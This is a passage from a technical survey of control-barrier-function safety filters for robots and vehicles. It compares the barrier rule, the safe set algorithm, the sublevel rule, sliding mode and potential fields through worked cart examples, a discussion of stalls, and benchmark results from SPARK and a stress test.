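On random problems with 32 inputs, the method took a median of about 0.05 ms, compared with about 0.5 ms for two general-purpose solvers in MATLAB. One of those solvers also failed on 7 of 1,920 solvable problems, all with limits that only just allowed a solution. A filter needs to distinguish such a failure from a state with no safe control (see "When input limits leave no safe control"). Rounding can hide the difference, so Autenrieb and colleagues add a check with guaranteed error bounds that classifies each case as feasible, infeasible or unresolved.

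They also simulated an aircraft with four control surfaces, each limited in deflection and speed. The autopilot's target angle of attack was 0.39 rad, above the safe maximum of 0.24 rad. Without the filter, the angle reached 0.41 rad. The filter kept it below the maximum at every recorded step and changed the command at 1,088 of 2,200 steps.

The projection also generally has no simple closed form when there are several constraints. One shortcut is to find the constraints that u0 violates and make the smallest correction that turns them all into equalities. In *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections*, Goel (2026) shows that this need not give the true projection. In the running example, u0 = (1, 0) violates the safety constraint and the limit u1 ≤ 0.9. Making both equalities gives (0.9, −1.425), which is far outside the limit on the second input. Even without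 that limit, this point would not be the projection, because (0.28, −0.96) satisfies both inequalities and is closer to u0. Goel gives a necessary and sufficient test for when the shortcut is exact, so a filter can use it in those cases.

### One formula for four methods

Wei and Liu split every control into a part along Lgφ and a part orthogonal to it. Only the first part affects φ̇, and they call it the safety component. The second is the efficiency component, because the machine can use it for its task without changing φ̇. For the nominal control, the safety component is μLgφ, where

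μ = Lgφ·u0/‖Lgφ‖².

The bound φ̇ ≤ ξ limits the same coefficient to at most

γ = (ξ − Lfφ)/‖Lgφ‖².

In the example, μ = 3/25 = 0.12 and γ = −3/25 = −0.12. The nominal control splits into (0.36, 0.48) along Lgφ and (0.64, −0.48) perpendicular to it. The projection replaces the first part with (−0.36, −0.48) and keeps the second, so the corrected control is again (0.28, −0.96).

Their general formula for an energy-function method is

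u = κLgφ + u0ᵉ + βw,

where u0ᵉ is the efficiency component of u0 and w is some vector orthogonal to Lgφ. Their Theorem 1 places four methods in this formula, all with β = 0. The methods differ only in κ, the coefficient that replaces μ.

| Method | κ when φ < 0 | κ when φ ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Potential field | μ | μ − c1 |
| Sliding mode | μ | μ − c2 |
| Safe set algorithm, ξ = −η | μ | the smaller of μ and γ |
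| Barrier method, ξ = −λφ | the smaller of μ and γ | the smaller of μ and γ |

The last two methods correct u0 only when μ exceeds γ, as Wei and Liu derive in their appendix. Their main text reverses this inequality in the indicator function, and a footnote presents the reversed form as the correction of a typo. With the reversed form, the filter would leave the dangerous control (1, 0) unchanged and replace a control that lowers φ quickly with one that only just meets the bound.

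The sliding mode algorithm subtracts c2·Lgφ whenever φ ≥ 0 instead of solving for the necessary correction. The designer must choose a constant c2 large enough to make φ̇ negative at every such state. In the example, φ̇ becomes 5 − 25c2, so any c2 above 0.2 works. If Lgφ were (0.3, 0.4) at another state, with the same Lfφ and u0, c2 would have to exceed 9.2. That value would make φ̇ about −225 at the first state, where the projection makes it −1. The projection adapts the correction to the state but needs Lfφ to do so, whereas a sliding mode controller only needs a bound on the worst case.

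The potential-field row is less well justified. A potential field prescribes a velocity for the robot's closest point to the obstacle, namely the nominal velocity minus c1 times the gradient of φ. Usually no motor commands produce exactly this velocity, so Wei and Liu start from u0 and take a single gradient step of size one on the squared error between the actual and prescribed velocities. This step is −c1·Lgφ plus a term from the system's drift. They set the drift term to zero on the grounds that their models are double integrators.

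For the cart, the drift term vanishes if the description of the point includes its velocity, because f = (v, 0) and g = (0, 1) are orthogonal. Adding friction proportional to speed is enough to make it nonzero. If the description contains only the position, both the drift term and the correction vanish, since an acceleration has no immediate effect on position. The theorem therefore shows that a potential field can take this form under special conditions, while the formula is exact for the two projection methods.

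### What a weighted distance changes

A designer may want to spare one actuator, perhaps because it is slow or wears out quickly. The filter can then minimise (u − u0)ᵀQ(u − u0), where Q is a positive definite matrix of weights. The closed form becomes

u = u0 − e·Q⁻¹Lgφ/(Lgφ·Q⁻¹Lgφ),

which Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, use with weights that may also vary with the state.

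Let Q penalise changes to the second input four times as heavily as changes to the first. Then Q⁻¹Lgφ = (3, 1), the denominator is 13, and the example gives u ≈ (−0.38, −0.46). The permitted half-plane is the same as before and φ̇ is again −1, but u is now a different point on the boundary. The safety component is still (−0.36, −0.48), while the efficiency component has shrunk from (0.64, −0.48) to almost zero. In Wei and Liu's formula, β is no longer zero.

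They suggest using this freedom for robot arms with more joints than the task requires. When the elbow has to move away from an obstacle, a suitable efficiency correction can keep the hand on its intended path.

### Potential fields as a source of barrier functions

Singletary, Klingebiel and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields*, connect potential fields with barrier functions in a different way. They consider a robot that controls its velocity directly. The repulsive part of a potential field comes from a potential U that is zero far from the obstacle and goes to infinity at the minimum permitted distance. They prove that

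φ = δ − 1/(1 + U)

is a valid energy function for this robot, for any small enough δ > 0. The attractive part of the field then serves as u0, and the projection replaces the addition of forces.

The safe set is slightly smaller than the set of permitted positions, and the difference disappears as δ goes to zero. Khatib's potential is U = ½(1/ρ − 1/ρ0)² within a range ρ0, where ρ is the distance left before the robot reaches the minimum separation. With ρ0 = 1 m and δ = 0.001, the safe set leaves out the permitted positions where ρ is less than about 2 cm.

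Singletary and colleagues summarise this by calling potential fields a special case of control barrier functions, but their proof concerns only the function U. The filter built from U generally gives different commands from the original field. For example, a potential field repels even a robot that is driving past an obstacle without approaching it, whereas the filter leaves that robot's velocity unchanged.

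Their first simulation has two obstacles between a robot and its goal. The potential field worked with ρ0 = 1 and 0.25, but the robot got stuck with 0.5 and oscillated with 0.1. With the barrier filter, the robot reached the goal without oscillating for every gain they tried. They then gave the robot inertia and used a second controller to track the filtered velocity. The filter still kept the robot safe with gains of 0.5 and 1. With a gain of 2 it did not, because the robot could not slow down in time, which is another instance of the relative-degree problem.

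A real quadrotor passed through a doorway 70 cm wide with the barrier filter but not with the potential field, which oscillated more than in simulation. The potential field was tuned and the filter's gain was left at 1, so tuning did not favour the filter. The comparison covered only one aircraft and one modern form of potential field. In another test, a wide wall blocked the way to the goal, and the filtered quadrotor flew up to the wall and stopped.

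### Safe but stuck

Stopping at the wall is correct behaviour for a safety filter. Projection provides safety but not what Ames and colleagues call liveness, the property that good things eventually happen. It minimises the change to the control at the present instant, regardless of where the machine will be a minute later.

A filtered machine can also get stuck even when a path around the obstacle exists. Suppose a robot controls its velocity, its goal is the origin, and a round obstacle lies directly between the robot and the goal. When the robot reaches the obstacle, u0 points straight into it. The filter removes the component of u0 towards the obstacle, which is all of u0, so the robot stands still. Control theorists call this state an undesired equilibrium.

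Mestres and colleagues give the exact condition for a machine to stall under a filter that uses the barrier rule. It stalls at a state where φ = 0 and the nominal motion f + g·u0 is a positive multiple of g·Q⁻¹Lgφ, so that the correction cancels the motion completely. The value of φ must be zero because φ̇ = −α(φ) while the filter is correcting the control, and φ̇ = 0 when the machine is at rest, so α(φ) = 0. The stalls depend on the nominal controller, the weights and the shape of the safe set, but not on the choice of φ for that set or on α, so retuning λ cannot remove them. Under the safe set algorithm, an active correction requires φ̇ ≤ −η, so the machine cannot stall in this way, but it can hover around φ = 0 as u0 pushes it towards the edge and the correction pushes it back.

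A stall matters less if it is unstable. In the example above, a robot slightly off the centre line slides round the obstacle and reaches the goal, but whether this happens depends on u0. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) describes a stall that attracts the robot from a whole region of starting points. The obstacle is a disc of radius 1.5 centred 3 units above the goal, and the controller corrects horizontal error more strongly than vertical error.

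A plain projection filter shows the same effect with u0 = −(6x1, x2). Let θ be the angle from the top of the disc. When the robot is on the edge, its speed along the edge, away from the top, is

sin θ·(3 − 7.5 cos θ).

This is negative for small positive θ, so the robot slides back to the top and stays there. The pull towards the centre line is stronger than the deflection by the round surface. The speed changes sign at about 66° on either side of the top, and beyond that the robot slides away from the top. The horizontal gain here is six times the vertical one. If it were at most three times, the stall at the top would be unstable.

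The filter in this example has three stalls, one attracting and two unstable. Mestres and colleagues prove that, apart from degenerate cases, a machine with two state variables and a single bounded obstacle has an odd number of stalls, with one more unstable than attracting. If every trajectory settles somewhere, at least one stall is unavoidable, because some trajectories pass the obstacle on the left and others on the right, and under a continuous controller there must be a trajectory between them that passes on neither side.

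### Adding a demand for progress

An obvious remedy is to add a progress requirement to the quadratic program. Reis and colleagues studied the standard version, which uses a control Lyapunov function V, a measure of distance from the goal that some control can always reduce. The program requires V to fall at a certain rate but allows violations, with a penalty weight p, because the safety and progress requirements could otherwise conflict and leave no solution.

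This softening creates new stalling points, even far from any obstacle. Consider the unstable system ẋ = x + u with V = x²/2 and the softened constraint V̇ ≤ −V. Because the program penalizes both the constraint violation, with weight p, and the size of the control, the system comes to rest at x = ±√(2/p) instead of zero. With p = 200, it stops 0.1 away from the goal. A larger p brings the resting point closer, but no finite p removes it. A plain filter can stall only on the boundary of the safe set, so adding the Lyapunov constraint makes matters worse in this respect. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) omits the constraint for a similar reason.

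Two modified programs deal with parts of the problem. Reis and colleagues rotate the function V while the robot moves, so that its gradient never lines up with the barrier function's near the obstacle. In their simulations this removed the stall at the top of the disc. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, object that this method assumes, without proving it, that the program still has a solution once the extra constraint is added. Their program needs no assumptions beyond those of the original one. It removes every unwanted equilibrium inside the safe set and one type on the boundary, but other types on the boundary can remain.

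### Circling and running away

A filtered machine can also keep moving without ever reaching its target. Mestres and colleagues construct a system with three state variables and a ball-shaped obstacle in which the state circles forever on the surface of the ball. This cycle exists for every α, whereas in two dimensions a steep enough linear α rules out such cycles.

Some machines even move off to infinity while remaining safe. Suppose a cart's nominal controller acts like a spring that pulls it back to q = 0, and the safety requirement is v ≥ q/2 − 1. The minimum safe velocity increases with q and is positive once q exceeds 2, so from there q grows forever whatever the controller does. Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems*, work out which starting states still return to the goal in systems of this kind,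 where a stable linear controller is subject to a single linear constraint. If the requirement is instead v ≥ −q/2 − 1, the cart may return faster from further away, and it reaches the goal from every start and for every positive gain. With v ≥ −1 it also always reaches the goal, but from far away it can only return at constant speed.

Their results show that if a linear nominal controller parks the cart at a point in front of the wall, and the filter uses the linear barrier chain for p ≥ 0, the cart always reaches that point. This holds for all positive gains, provided that the brakes and motor have no limits.

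### Designing the nominal controller and the filter together

Since stalls depend on u0, several authors treat the nominal controller as part of the safety design. In the best case the filter never has to act. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) gives a way to achieve this for linear systems whose relative degree equals the number of state variables, as is the case for the cart. The barrier chain requires u ≥ −(λ1 + λ2)v − λ1λ2p. If the nominal controller uses the same gains and aims for a parking place p* > 0,

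u0 = −(λ1 + λ2)v − λ1λ2(p − p*),

it exceeds the required minimum by λ1λ2p* at every state. The price is that steep barrier gains force steep control gains. From rest at 5 m, with p* = 3 m, the controller asks for 2 m/s² towards the wall if both gains are 1 per second, but for 18 m/s² if both are 3. The cart can deliver only 5.

Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) instead tune the nominal gains, the weight matrix and λ together in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*. They simulate the filtered system from many starting states, penalise runs that end far from the goal, and adjust the parameters while keeping the nominal controller stable. In their obstacle-avoidance examples, this could remove the attracting stalls. A single unstable stall is the best one can expect around an obstacle, for the reason given above. Mestres and colleagues also found a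 non-convex obstacle that has an attracting stall for every stabilising nominal controller, so tuning is not always enough.

Another option is to filter the goal and leave the control law unchanged. Arslan and Atanasov argue that changing the control directly interferes with the stability of the original controller. They define a control barrier corridor as the set of goals for which the nominal controller satisfies the barrier rule at the current state. For a cart that controls its velocity, with u0 = K(p* − p), the rule u0 ≥ −λp permits every goal p* ≥ (1 − λ/K)p. When λ = K, these are exactly the goals in front of the wall. With a larger λ, the corridor also includes goals behind the wall.

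The robot then pursues a sequence of nearby goals, each inside the current corridor, along a path to its final destination. A separate component, such as the slow long-term planner in Liu's design, has to supply that path, because finding the way out of a U-shaped obstacle requires planning beyond the current instant.

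## When each method intervenes, and how hard

The choice of ξ in the bound φ̇ ≤ ξ determines both when a safety filter acts and how strongly. In 2019 Wei and Liu added a third rule to the barrier rule and the safe set algorithm. They called it the sublevel safe set algorithm and built it from parts of the other two. For the same φ, the three rules impose these bounds:

| Rule | Inside, φ < 0 | On the boundary, φ = 0 | Outside, φ > 0 |
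|---|---|---|---|
| Safe set algorithm | none | φ̇ ≤ −η | φ̇ ≤ −η |
| Barrier rule | φ̇ ≤ −λφ, which is positive | φ̇ ≤ 0 | φ̇ ≤ −λφ |
| Sublevel rule | none | φ̇ ≤ 0 | φ̇ ≤ −λφ |

The sublevel rule agrees with the safe set algorithm inside the set and with the barrier rule everywhere else. *Safe Control of Arbitrary Nonlinear Systems using Dynamic Extension* (Yao, Wei and Liu, 2021) writes all three as φ̇ ≤ −(λφ + δ), where λ and δ may change with φ. The barrier rule has a constant gain λ and δ = 0. The sublevel rule also has δ = 0, but its λ is finite outside the set and infinite inside, which removes the bound there. (The paper prints minus infinity here, which would forbid every control.)

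Papers do not always use the names consistently. For instance, *Safe Hierarchical Navigation in Crowded Dynamic Uncertain Environments* (2023) gives the condition of the safe set algorithm as φ̇ ≤ −ηφ for φ ≥ 0, which is the sublevel rule.

### The cart at 2 m/s

Suppose the cart coasts towards the wall at 2 m/s and its nominal controller never brakes, so u0 = 0. Let k = 0.5 s (half the earlier value), η = 0.5 m/s and λ = 2 per second. The index is φ = −p − 0.5v and its rate is φ̇ = −v − 0.5u. At this speed, φ = 1 − p, so the cart reaches the boundary of the set 1 m from the wall.

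The safe set algorithm does nothing until 1 m, where it requires 2 − 0.5u ≤ −0.5, so u must be at least 5 m/s², the most the brakes can deliver. The sublevel rule also does nothing until 1 m, but there it requires only 2 − 0.5u ≤ 0, or u ≥ 4 m/s².

Under the barrier rule, the bound is u ≥ 4(|v| − p). At 2 m/s, this bound becomes positive when the cart is 2 m from the wall, so the filter starts braking there. The deceleration after t seconds is 8te^(−2t), which rises from zero to a peak of about 1.5 m/s² after half a second, when the cart is 1.1 m from the wall. During braking, φ = −e^(−2t), so the cart approaches the boundary but never reaches it.

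| Rule | Braking starts at | Peak braking | Time from 2 m to 0.5 m | Total squared correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier rule | 2 m | 1.5 m/s² | 1.05 s | 2 m²/s³ |
| Sublevel rule | 1 m | 4 m/s² | 0.85 s | 4 m²/s³ |
| Safe set algorithm | 1 m | 5 m/s² | 0.85 s | 6 m²/s³ |

The last column is the integral of (u − u0)² over the whole approach. All three filters eventually reduce the cart's speed by the same 2 m/s, so the differences in this column come from how unevenly they spread that reduction over time.

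Under the sublevel rule, the cart stays on φ = 0 after the first correction, and the braking fades from 4 m/s² as the cart slows. Under the safe set algorithm, the first correction pushes φ just below zero. The filter then releases the brakes, φ climbs again, and the cycle repeats. If the switching is very fast, the brakes are on for 80% of the time at first, and the average deceleration is again 4 m/s². The two carts therefore move almost identically, but one brakes smoothly and the other alternates between 5 m/s² and nothing. ("Why invariance follows, premise by premise" takes up this switching.)

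The margin η also uses up some of the available braking. On the boundary, the safe set algorithm needs 2|v| + 1 m/s² and the other two rules need 2|v|. With brakes limited to 5 m/s², the safe set algorithm can meet its bound at speeds up to 2 m/s, and the other two can meet theirs at up to 2.5 m/s.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares how often filters intervene by defining the filter-inactive set, the states where a filter leaves the nominal control unchanged. For the same φ, u0 and λ, every state in the barrier rule's inactive set is also in the sublevel rule's. The safe set algorithm has no such fixed relation to the sublevel rule. At φ = 0.1, for example, a nominal control that lowers φ at 0.3 m/s satisfies the sublevel rule, which requires 0.2 m/s, but not the safe set algorithm, which requires 0.5 m/s. A filter with a larger inactive set can still intervene harder. The sublevel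 rule intervenes later than the barrier rule and then has to brake the cart nearly three times as hard.

### What the gain of the barrier rule changes

The barrier rule intervenes early and gently only if λ is moderate. For a cart approaching at constant speed, it starts to brake at a distance of |v|(k + 1/λ). At 2 m/s with k = 0.5 s, this gives:

| λ (per second) | Braking starts at | Peak braking |
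|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 m | 0.6 m/s² |
| 2 | 2 m | 1.5 m/s² |
| 10 | 1.2 m | 2.7 m/s² |
| towards infinity | 1 m | 4 m/s² |

With a very large λ, the barrier rule behaves like the sublevel rule for any cart that starts inside the set. A designer can therefore choose anything between early, light braking and late, hard braking by adjusting λ in the barrier rule.

*Auxiliary-Variable Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2025) shows the same trade-off in simulations of a braking vehicle. Larger gains made the vehicle brake later and harder. With large gains and weak brakes, the quadratic program no longer had a solution after 25.3 seconds because too little distance remained.

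The shape of α also affects how quickly the system can approach the boundary. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) compares square-root, linear and quadratic functions in a cruise-control problem. The square root lets the car approach the boundary fastest. The quadratic function tends to keep the car away because, near zero, it is much smaller than the linear one and permits only a very slow approach.

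### Returning from outside the set

A machine can end up outside the set because another car cuts in or a sensor corrects an earlier error. If φ = 0.2 at that point, the safe set algorithm requires φ to fall at 0.5 m/s or faster, so the state returns to the set within 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 s. The barrier and sublevel rules guarantee only φ ≤ 0.2e^(−2t). This bound is still 0.09 after 0.4 s, falls to 0.01 after 1.5 s and never reaches zero.

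When φ is above 0.25, λφ exceeds η, so the exponential rules are faster. From φ = 1, they bring φ down to 0.25 within 0.7 s, whereas the safe set algorithm may take 1.5 s. This assumes that the actuators can deliver such rates.

For the cart, the slow final part of an exponential return has a physical consequence. Let the cart be 0.8 m from the wall and approaching at 2 m/s, which gives φ = 0.2. The safe set algorithm brakes at 5 m/s² and has the cart back in the set after 0.4 s, when it is 31 cm from the wall. The other two rules start with 4.8 m/s², and if the filter brakes no harder than necessary, the position is

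p = (0.8 − 0.4t)e^(−2t).

This reaches zero after 2 s. The cart touches the wall at less than 1 cm/s and would go about 1 mm into it. The collision happens even though φ is falling exactly as the rule requires, because only φ ≤ 0 rules out moving towards the wall at p = 0, and φ stays positive throughout. A gain of λ = 2.5 would be just enough to keep this cart off the wall, but it would initially require braking at 5 m/s², the same as the safe set algorithm.

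Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, simulate a more extreme case, in which an object moves towards a wall at 25 m/s and its controller should keep it at least 2 m away. The filter uses the linear barrier chain and can command unlimited acceleration. When the object starts 4 m from the wall, it meets the distance requirement but is moving too fast to be in the invariant set, and it hits the wall. They propose a bound that becomes infinitely strict as the object nears the wall. This prevented the collision in their simulations, but with peak accelerations of around 10⁸ m/s² (the paper prints the exponent with a minus sign), which no real machine could achieve.

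The exponential return slows as the state nears the safe set, but it tolerates disturbances well. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) defines a function V that equals φ outside the safe set and zero inside it. The barrier rule makes V decrease at every state outside the set, so V is a Lyapunov function and the safe set is asymptotically stable. The paper also shows that under a small persistent disturbance, the state still settles into a set slightly larger than the safe set.

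Suppose a slope that the model omits pushes the cart towards the wall at 0.4 m/s², which adds 0.2 m/s to φ̇. Under the barrier rule, φ can then settle as high as 0.2/λ = 0.1. Under the safe set algorithm with a constant η, φ still falls at 0.3 m/s or faster, so the cart returns to the set. A push of 1.2 m/s² adds 0.6 m/s, which is more than η, so the safe set algorithm no longer guarantees any limit on φ. The barrier rule still limits φ to 0.3, as long as the brakes can deliver what it requires. The safe set algorithm therefore brings the cart back into the set only if the disturbance adds less than η to φ̇, while the barrier rule may leave the cart outside the set but limits how far φ rises over a wider range of disturbances.

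Several authors have modified the barrier rule so that it also returns in finite time. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-time Convergent Control Barrier Functions with Feasibility Guarantees*, add a margin r > 0. In terms of φ, the condition is

φ̇ ≤ −λ(φ + r).

The state now moves toward φ = −r and reaches φ = 0 within ln(1 + φ(0)/r)/λ seconds. With r = 0.05, the cart at φ = 0.2 starts by braking at 5 m/s² and returns to φ = 0 within 0.8 s, twice the time the safe set algorithm needs. To return within 0.4 s, r must be about 0.16, but then the cart would have to start by braking at about 5.5 m/s², which is more than it can deliver.

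An older version replaces λφ with γφ^ρ outside the set, with 0 ≤ ρ < 1. *Continuous Reachability Task Transition Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) uses this version to drive a robot into a series of target sets. At ρ = 0, the required rate is the constant γ, which is the safe set algorithm's bound with η = γ. Li and colleagues object to this family because, for ρ between 0 and 1, the slope of φ^ρ becomes infinite at the boundary, which can make the control chatter.

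A designer can also prescribe the whole return to the safe set. Chen, Cassandras and colleagues (2026), in *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking*, make φ follow a chosen schedule that reaches zero at a set time. They note that schedules that make most of the correction early may need more control effort or exceed the input limits. For the cart, a straight-line schedule from 0.2 to 0 over 0.4 s gives the same return as the safe set algorithm.

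### Does the sublevel rule combine both strengths?

Wei and Liu proposed the sublevel rule because the barrier rule may correct a machine that is still far from danger, and the safe set algorithm corrects small violations at the same rate as large ones. They argued that the sublevel rule should be more efficient than both, whatever the parameters.

The cart example supports part of this argument. The sublevel rule starts intervening as late as the safe set algorithm and then brakes less, so it is smoother. It also brings the cart to 0.5 m about 0.2 s sooner than the barrier rule with the same λ.

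But the sublevel rule starts braking later than the barrier rule, so it loses the barrier rule's low peak braking of 1.5 m/s². Unlike the safe set algorithm, it also does not bring a system that starts outside the safe set back in finite time. The sublevel rule might suit a warehouse that needs fast carts, while the barrier rule would be better for a tram with standing passengers.

Wei and Liu tested their claim in simulation with a benchmark of four robots: a ball moving in a plane, a wheeled robot, a two-joint arm and a four-joint arm. Each robot had to reach a series of goals near a simulated human, whose behaviour the researchers modelled on demonstrations by three people. In the main test, the human did not react to the robot. Every method ran on the same 40 scenarios of 30 seconds each and used the squared-distance index given earlier.

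Their hybrid score is the largest average number of goals that a method reached without any collision, across all the parameter values they tried:

| Method | Ball | Wheeled robot | Two-joint arm | Four-joint arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sublevel rule | 7.23 | 3.13 | 0.96 | 5.23 |
| Barrier rule | 6.07 | 2.73 | 0.37 | 2.53 |
| Safe set algorithm | 5.17 | 2.37 | collided | 4.53 |
| Sliding mode | 5.37 | 3.23 | 0.39 | 5.83 |
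| Potential field | 2.50 | collided | 0.03 | 4.10 |

As predicted, the sublevel rule beat both of the methods it combines, the barrier rule and the safe set algorithm, on all four robots. Sliding mode, the simplest method after potential fields, beat the sublevel rule on two of them, which surprised Wei and Liu. The barrier rule did better than the safe set algorithm on three robots but much worse on the four-joint arm, so even in this one benchmark the ranking of the two main methods depended on the robot.

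The table gives one score per cell and no measure of spread. Each score comes from the parameters that did best on the test scenarios, so it measures what a method can achieve when it is tuned on the same scenarios used to test it.

A second metric, the safety score, is harder to interpret. It adds up the rate at which the distance changes, weighted by a function of the distance itself. As printed, the formula penalises a robot for rushing towards the human, then cancels that penalty when the robot retreats over the same distance. Apart from small time-step errors, the total depends only on the first and last distances. Wei and Liu describe the score as a penalty for threatening the human, but the printed formula does not achieve this.

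A comparison in crowds four years later favoured the safe set algorithm. *Safe and Sample-efficient Reinforcement Learning for Clustered Dynamic Environments* (2023) applied both rules to a learned policy with the same φ, and the barrier rule's collision rate was 1.0% higher. The paper's explanation is that the barrier rule imposes a constraint for every nearby obstacle, including harmless ones, which can leave no room to avoid the dangerous one. ("When several safety constraints conflict" returns to this problem.) This explanation also depends on λ, which sets how tight those constraints are. At φ = −1, the barrier rule lets φ rise at up to 10 m/s if λ = 10, which hardly restricts a slow robot, but at only up to 0.1 m/s if λ = 0.1.

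### The SPARK humanoid benchmark

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *SPARK*, using a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot that had to reach goals among floating spheres. The robot could move its whole body in four tasks, and only its arms and waist in the other four, where its pelvis was fixed. Each type of task had 10 or 50 obstacles, either static or moving at random. The robot's body carried 19 spheres that had to stay clear of the obstacles, so with 50 obstacles the robot had to keep 950 pairs apart and also avoid colliding with itself.

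A run counted as a success if the robot reached its goal within 200 steps without a collision. The table gives the success rates in percent, with the gain λ in brackets for the two rules that use one.

| Task | Safe set algorithm | Barrier rule (λ) | Sublevel rule (λ) | Sliding mode | Potential field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole body, 10 static | 97 | 100 (80) | 100 (60) | 97 | 95 |
| Whole body, 50 static | 93 | 93 (100) | 93 (60) | 63 | 57 |
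| Whole body, 10 moving | 98 | 88 (3) | 100 (200) | 98 | 95 |
| Whole body, 50 moving | 78 | 85 (100) | 85 (100) | 47 | 57 |
| Fixed base, 10 static | 100 | 100 (20) | 100 (10) | 100 | 67 |
| Fixed base, 50 static | 87 | 70 (6) | 90 (0.4) | 95 | 42 |
| Fixed base, 10 moving | 88 | 55 (0.5) | 90 (0.7) | 95 | 63 |
| Fixed base, 50 moving | 82 | 48 (1) | 80 (0.01) | 95 | 42 |

According to the paper, each method ran in 50 environment settings, but the printed rates fit 60. For example, a rate of 0.9667 is 58 out of 60, which is impossible with 50 settings. The appendix gives the share of one method's successes in which another method also succeeded, and these figures fit 50 settings. For the last task in the table, they imply 40 successes for the safe set algorithm, 22 for the barrier rule and 39 for the sublevel rule. In every task, the counts out of 60 exceed the counts out of 50 by 4 to 10.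 The main table could therefore include ten extra settings, though the paper mentions none. The large differences between methods appear in both sets of figures.

Differences of one or two runs, such as 82% against 80%, mean little with so few settings. The evidence for a gap between the safe set algorithm and the barrier rule in the last task is much stronger. Of the appendix's 50 settings, the safe set algorithm succeeded in 19 where the barrier rule failed, and the reverse happened once.

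The sublevel rule was best or tied for best in all four whole-body tasks, and sliding mode in all four fixed-base tasks. The optimisation-based methods significantly outperformed sliding mode only in the whole-body tasks with 50 obstacles, though Sun and colleagues state this result without that restriction.

The barrier rule's results largely tracked its gain, λ. Sun and colleagues tuned every method separately for each task. In the three whole-body tasks where λ was 80 or 100, the barrier rule had the same success rate as the sublevel rule, as one would expect, since a large λ hardly restricts the robot inside the set. In the fourth whole-body task, λ was 3 and the barrier rule had a lower success rate than the sublevel rule.

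In the fixed-base task with 10 moving obstacles, the two rules had similar gains, 0.5 and 0.7, so they required similar corrections outside the set. They differed mainly inside it, where the barrier rule limited how fast the robot could approach any obstacle. At 5 cm from the boundary and λ = 0.5, the limit is 2.5 cm/s. The barrier rule succeeded in 55% of the settings and the sublevel rule in 90%. The success rate does not distinguish collisions from timeouts, so some of the failures may have been robots that were too slow to reach their goals in 200 steps.

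The barrier rule may also have been poorly tuned. λ was chosen for the best balance between average safety and goal-tracking scores, and success rate was a separate measure. The whole-body robot's environment safety score was 0.37 out of 1 with 10 moving obstacles and λ = 3, but 0.90 with 50 moving obstacles and λ = 100. The crowded task should be harder, so a larger λ would probably have helped in the easier one too. Testing several values of λ on the same task would settle this.

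### A stress test with few runs

Ghosh, Sowa and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, took one whole-body case from SPARK with static obstacles and made it harder. They changed the number of obstacles, added noise to the measured distances and delayed the obstacle data by up to 10 simulation steps. The crowding test gave these numbers of time steps in collision:

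| Method | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier rule | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| Sublevel rule | 0 | 164 | 136 |
| Safe set algorithm | 166 | 314 | 294 |
| Sliding mode | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| Potential field | 0 | 258 | 646 |

Here the barrier rule did better than the sublevel rule in both crowded settings, and the safe set algorithm was the only method that collided among 5 obstacles. Three of the five methods had fewer collision steps with 30 obstacles than with 15, which suggests that the particular arrangement of obstacles mattered a good deal. The baseline comparison used only three random seeds, and the crowding results include no measure of spread. Ghosh and colleagues say full runs often took several hours per seed, and they warn against generalising from one case.

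The metric also counts time steps in collision, so one contact of 166 steps scores the same as 166 one-step contacts, and a method that is slow to leave an obstacle does badly. The filters also repeatedly failed to find a solution, so some collisions may have happened at states with no permitted control. Ghosh and colleagues did not count these failures.

With noisy distances, the barrier and sublevel rules stayed relatively stable, while the potential field got much worse. With delayed data, the methods' results differed less. At the longest delay, the safe set algorithm had the most collision steps.

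A rule that makes its first correction at the boundary is vulnerable to delay. When the cart moves at 2 m/s without braking, φ also rises at 2 m/s. If the value of φ reaches the filter 0.1 s late, the safe set algorithm and the sublevel rule both start correcting at φ = 0.2, already outside the set. The barrier rule with λ = 2 also starts 0.1 s late, but it starts at φ = −0.8 and still keeps the cart inside. This advantage disappears with a large λ, because the barrier rule then also starts close to the boundary.

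### Velocity commands hide the cost of waiting

The SPARK filters choose velocities, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the robot can follow any velocity command immediately. Real motors have limited torque, so the robot may lag behind the command. The stress test case relied on the same assumption. SPARK's experiments on a real robot used only the safe set algorithm, so they do not show how the methods compare on hardware.

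Suppose the cart could set its velocity directly. With φ = −p, the sublevel rule lets the cart travel at 2 m/s right up to the wall and stop there instantly. Intervening this late is safe because the cart needs no stopping distance. The barrier rule with λ = 2 starts slowing the cart 1 m from the wall, which delays it without making it safer. A benchmark with velocity commands therefore favours late intervention.

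If the real cart receives the same velocity commands, the sublevel filter commands a stop only at the wall, too late to avoid the 40 cm overshoot calculated earlier. The barrier filter's commands require a deceleration of λ times the speed. With λ = 2, that is 4 m/s² at 2 m/s, within the cart's limit of 5 m/s². With λ = 100, the value that worked well in two of SPARK's whole-body tasks, the commands would require 200 m/s² at the same speed.

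## Why invariance follows, premise by premise

The barrier rule and the safe set algorithm each have a theorem giving conditions under which the machine stays in its safe set. The theorems assume smooth functions, a controller that varies regularly with the state, an exact model and a filter that reacts at every instant. Small examples show what goes wrong when one of these premises fails.

### The barrier theorem

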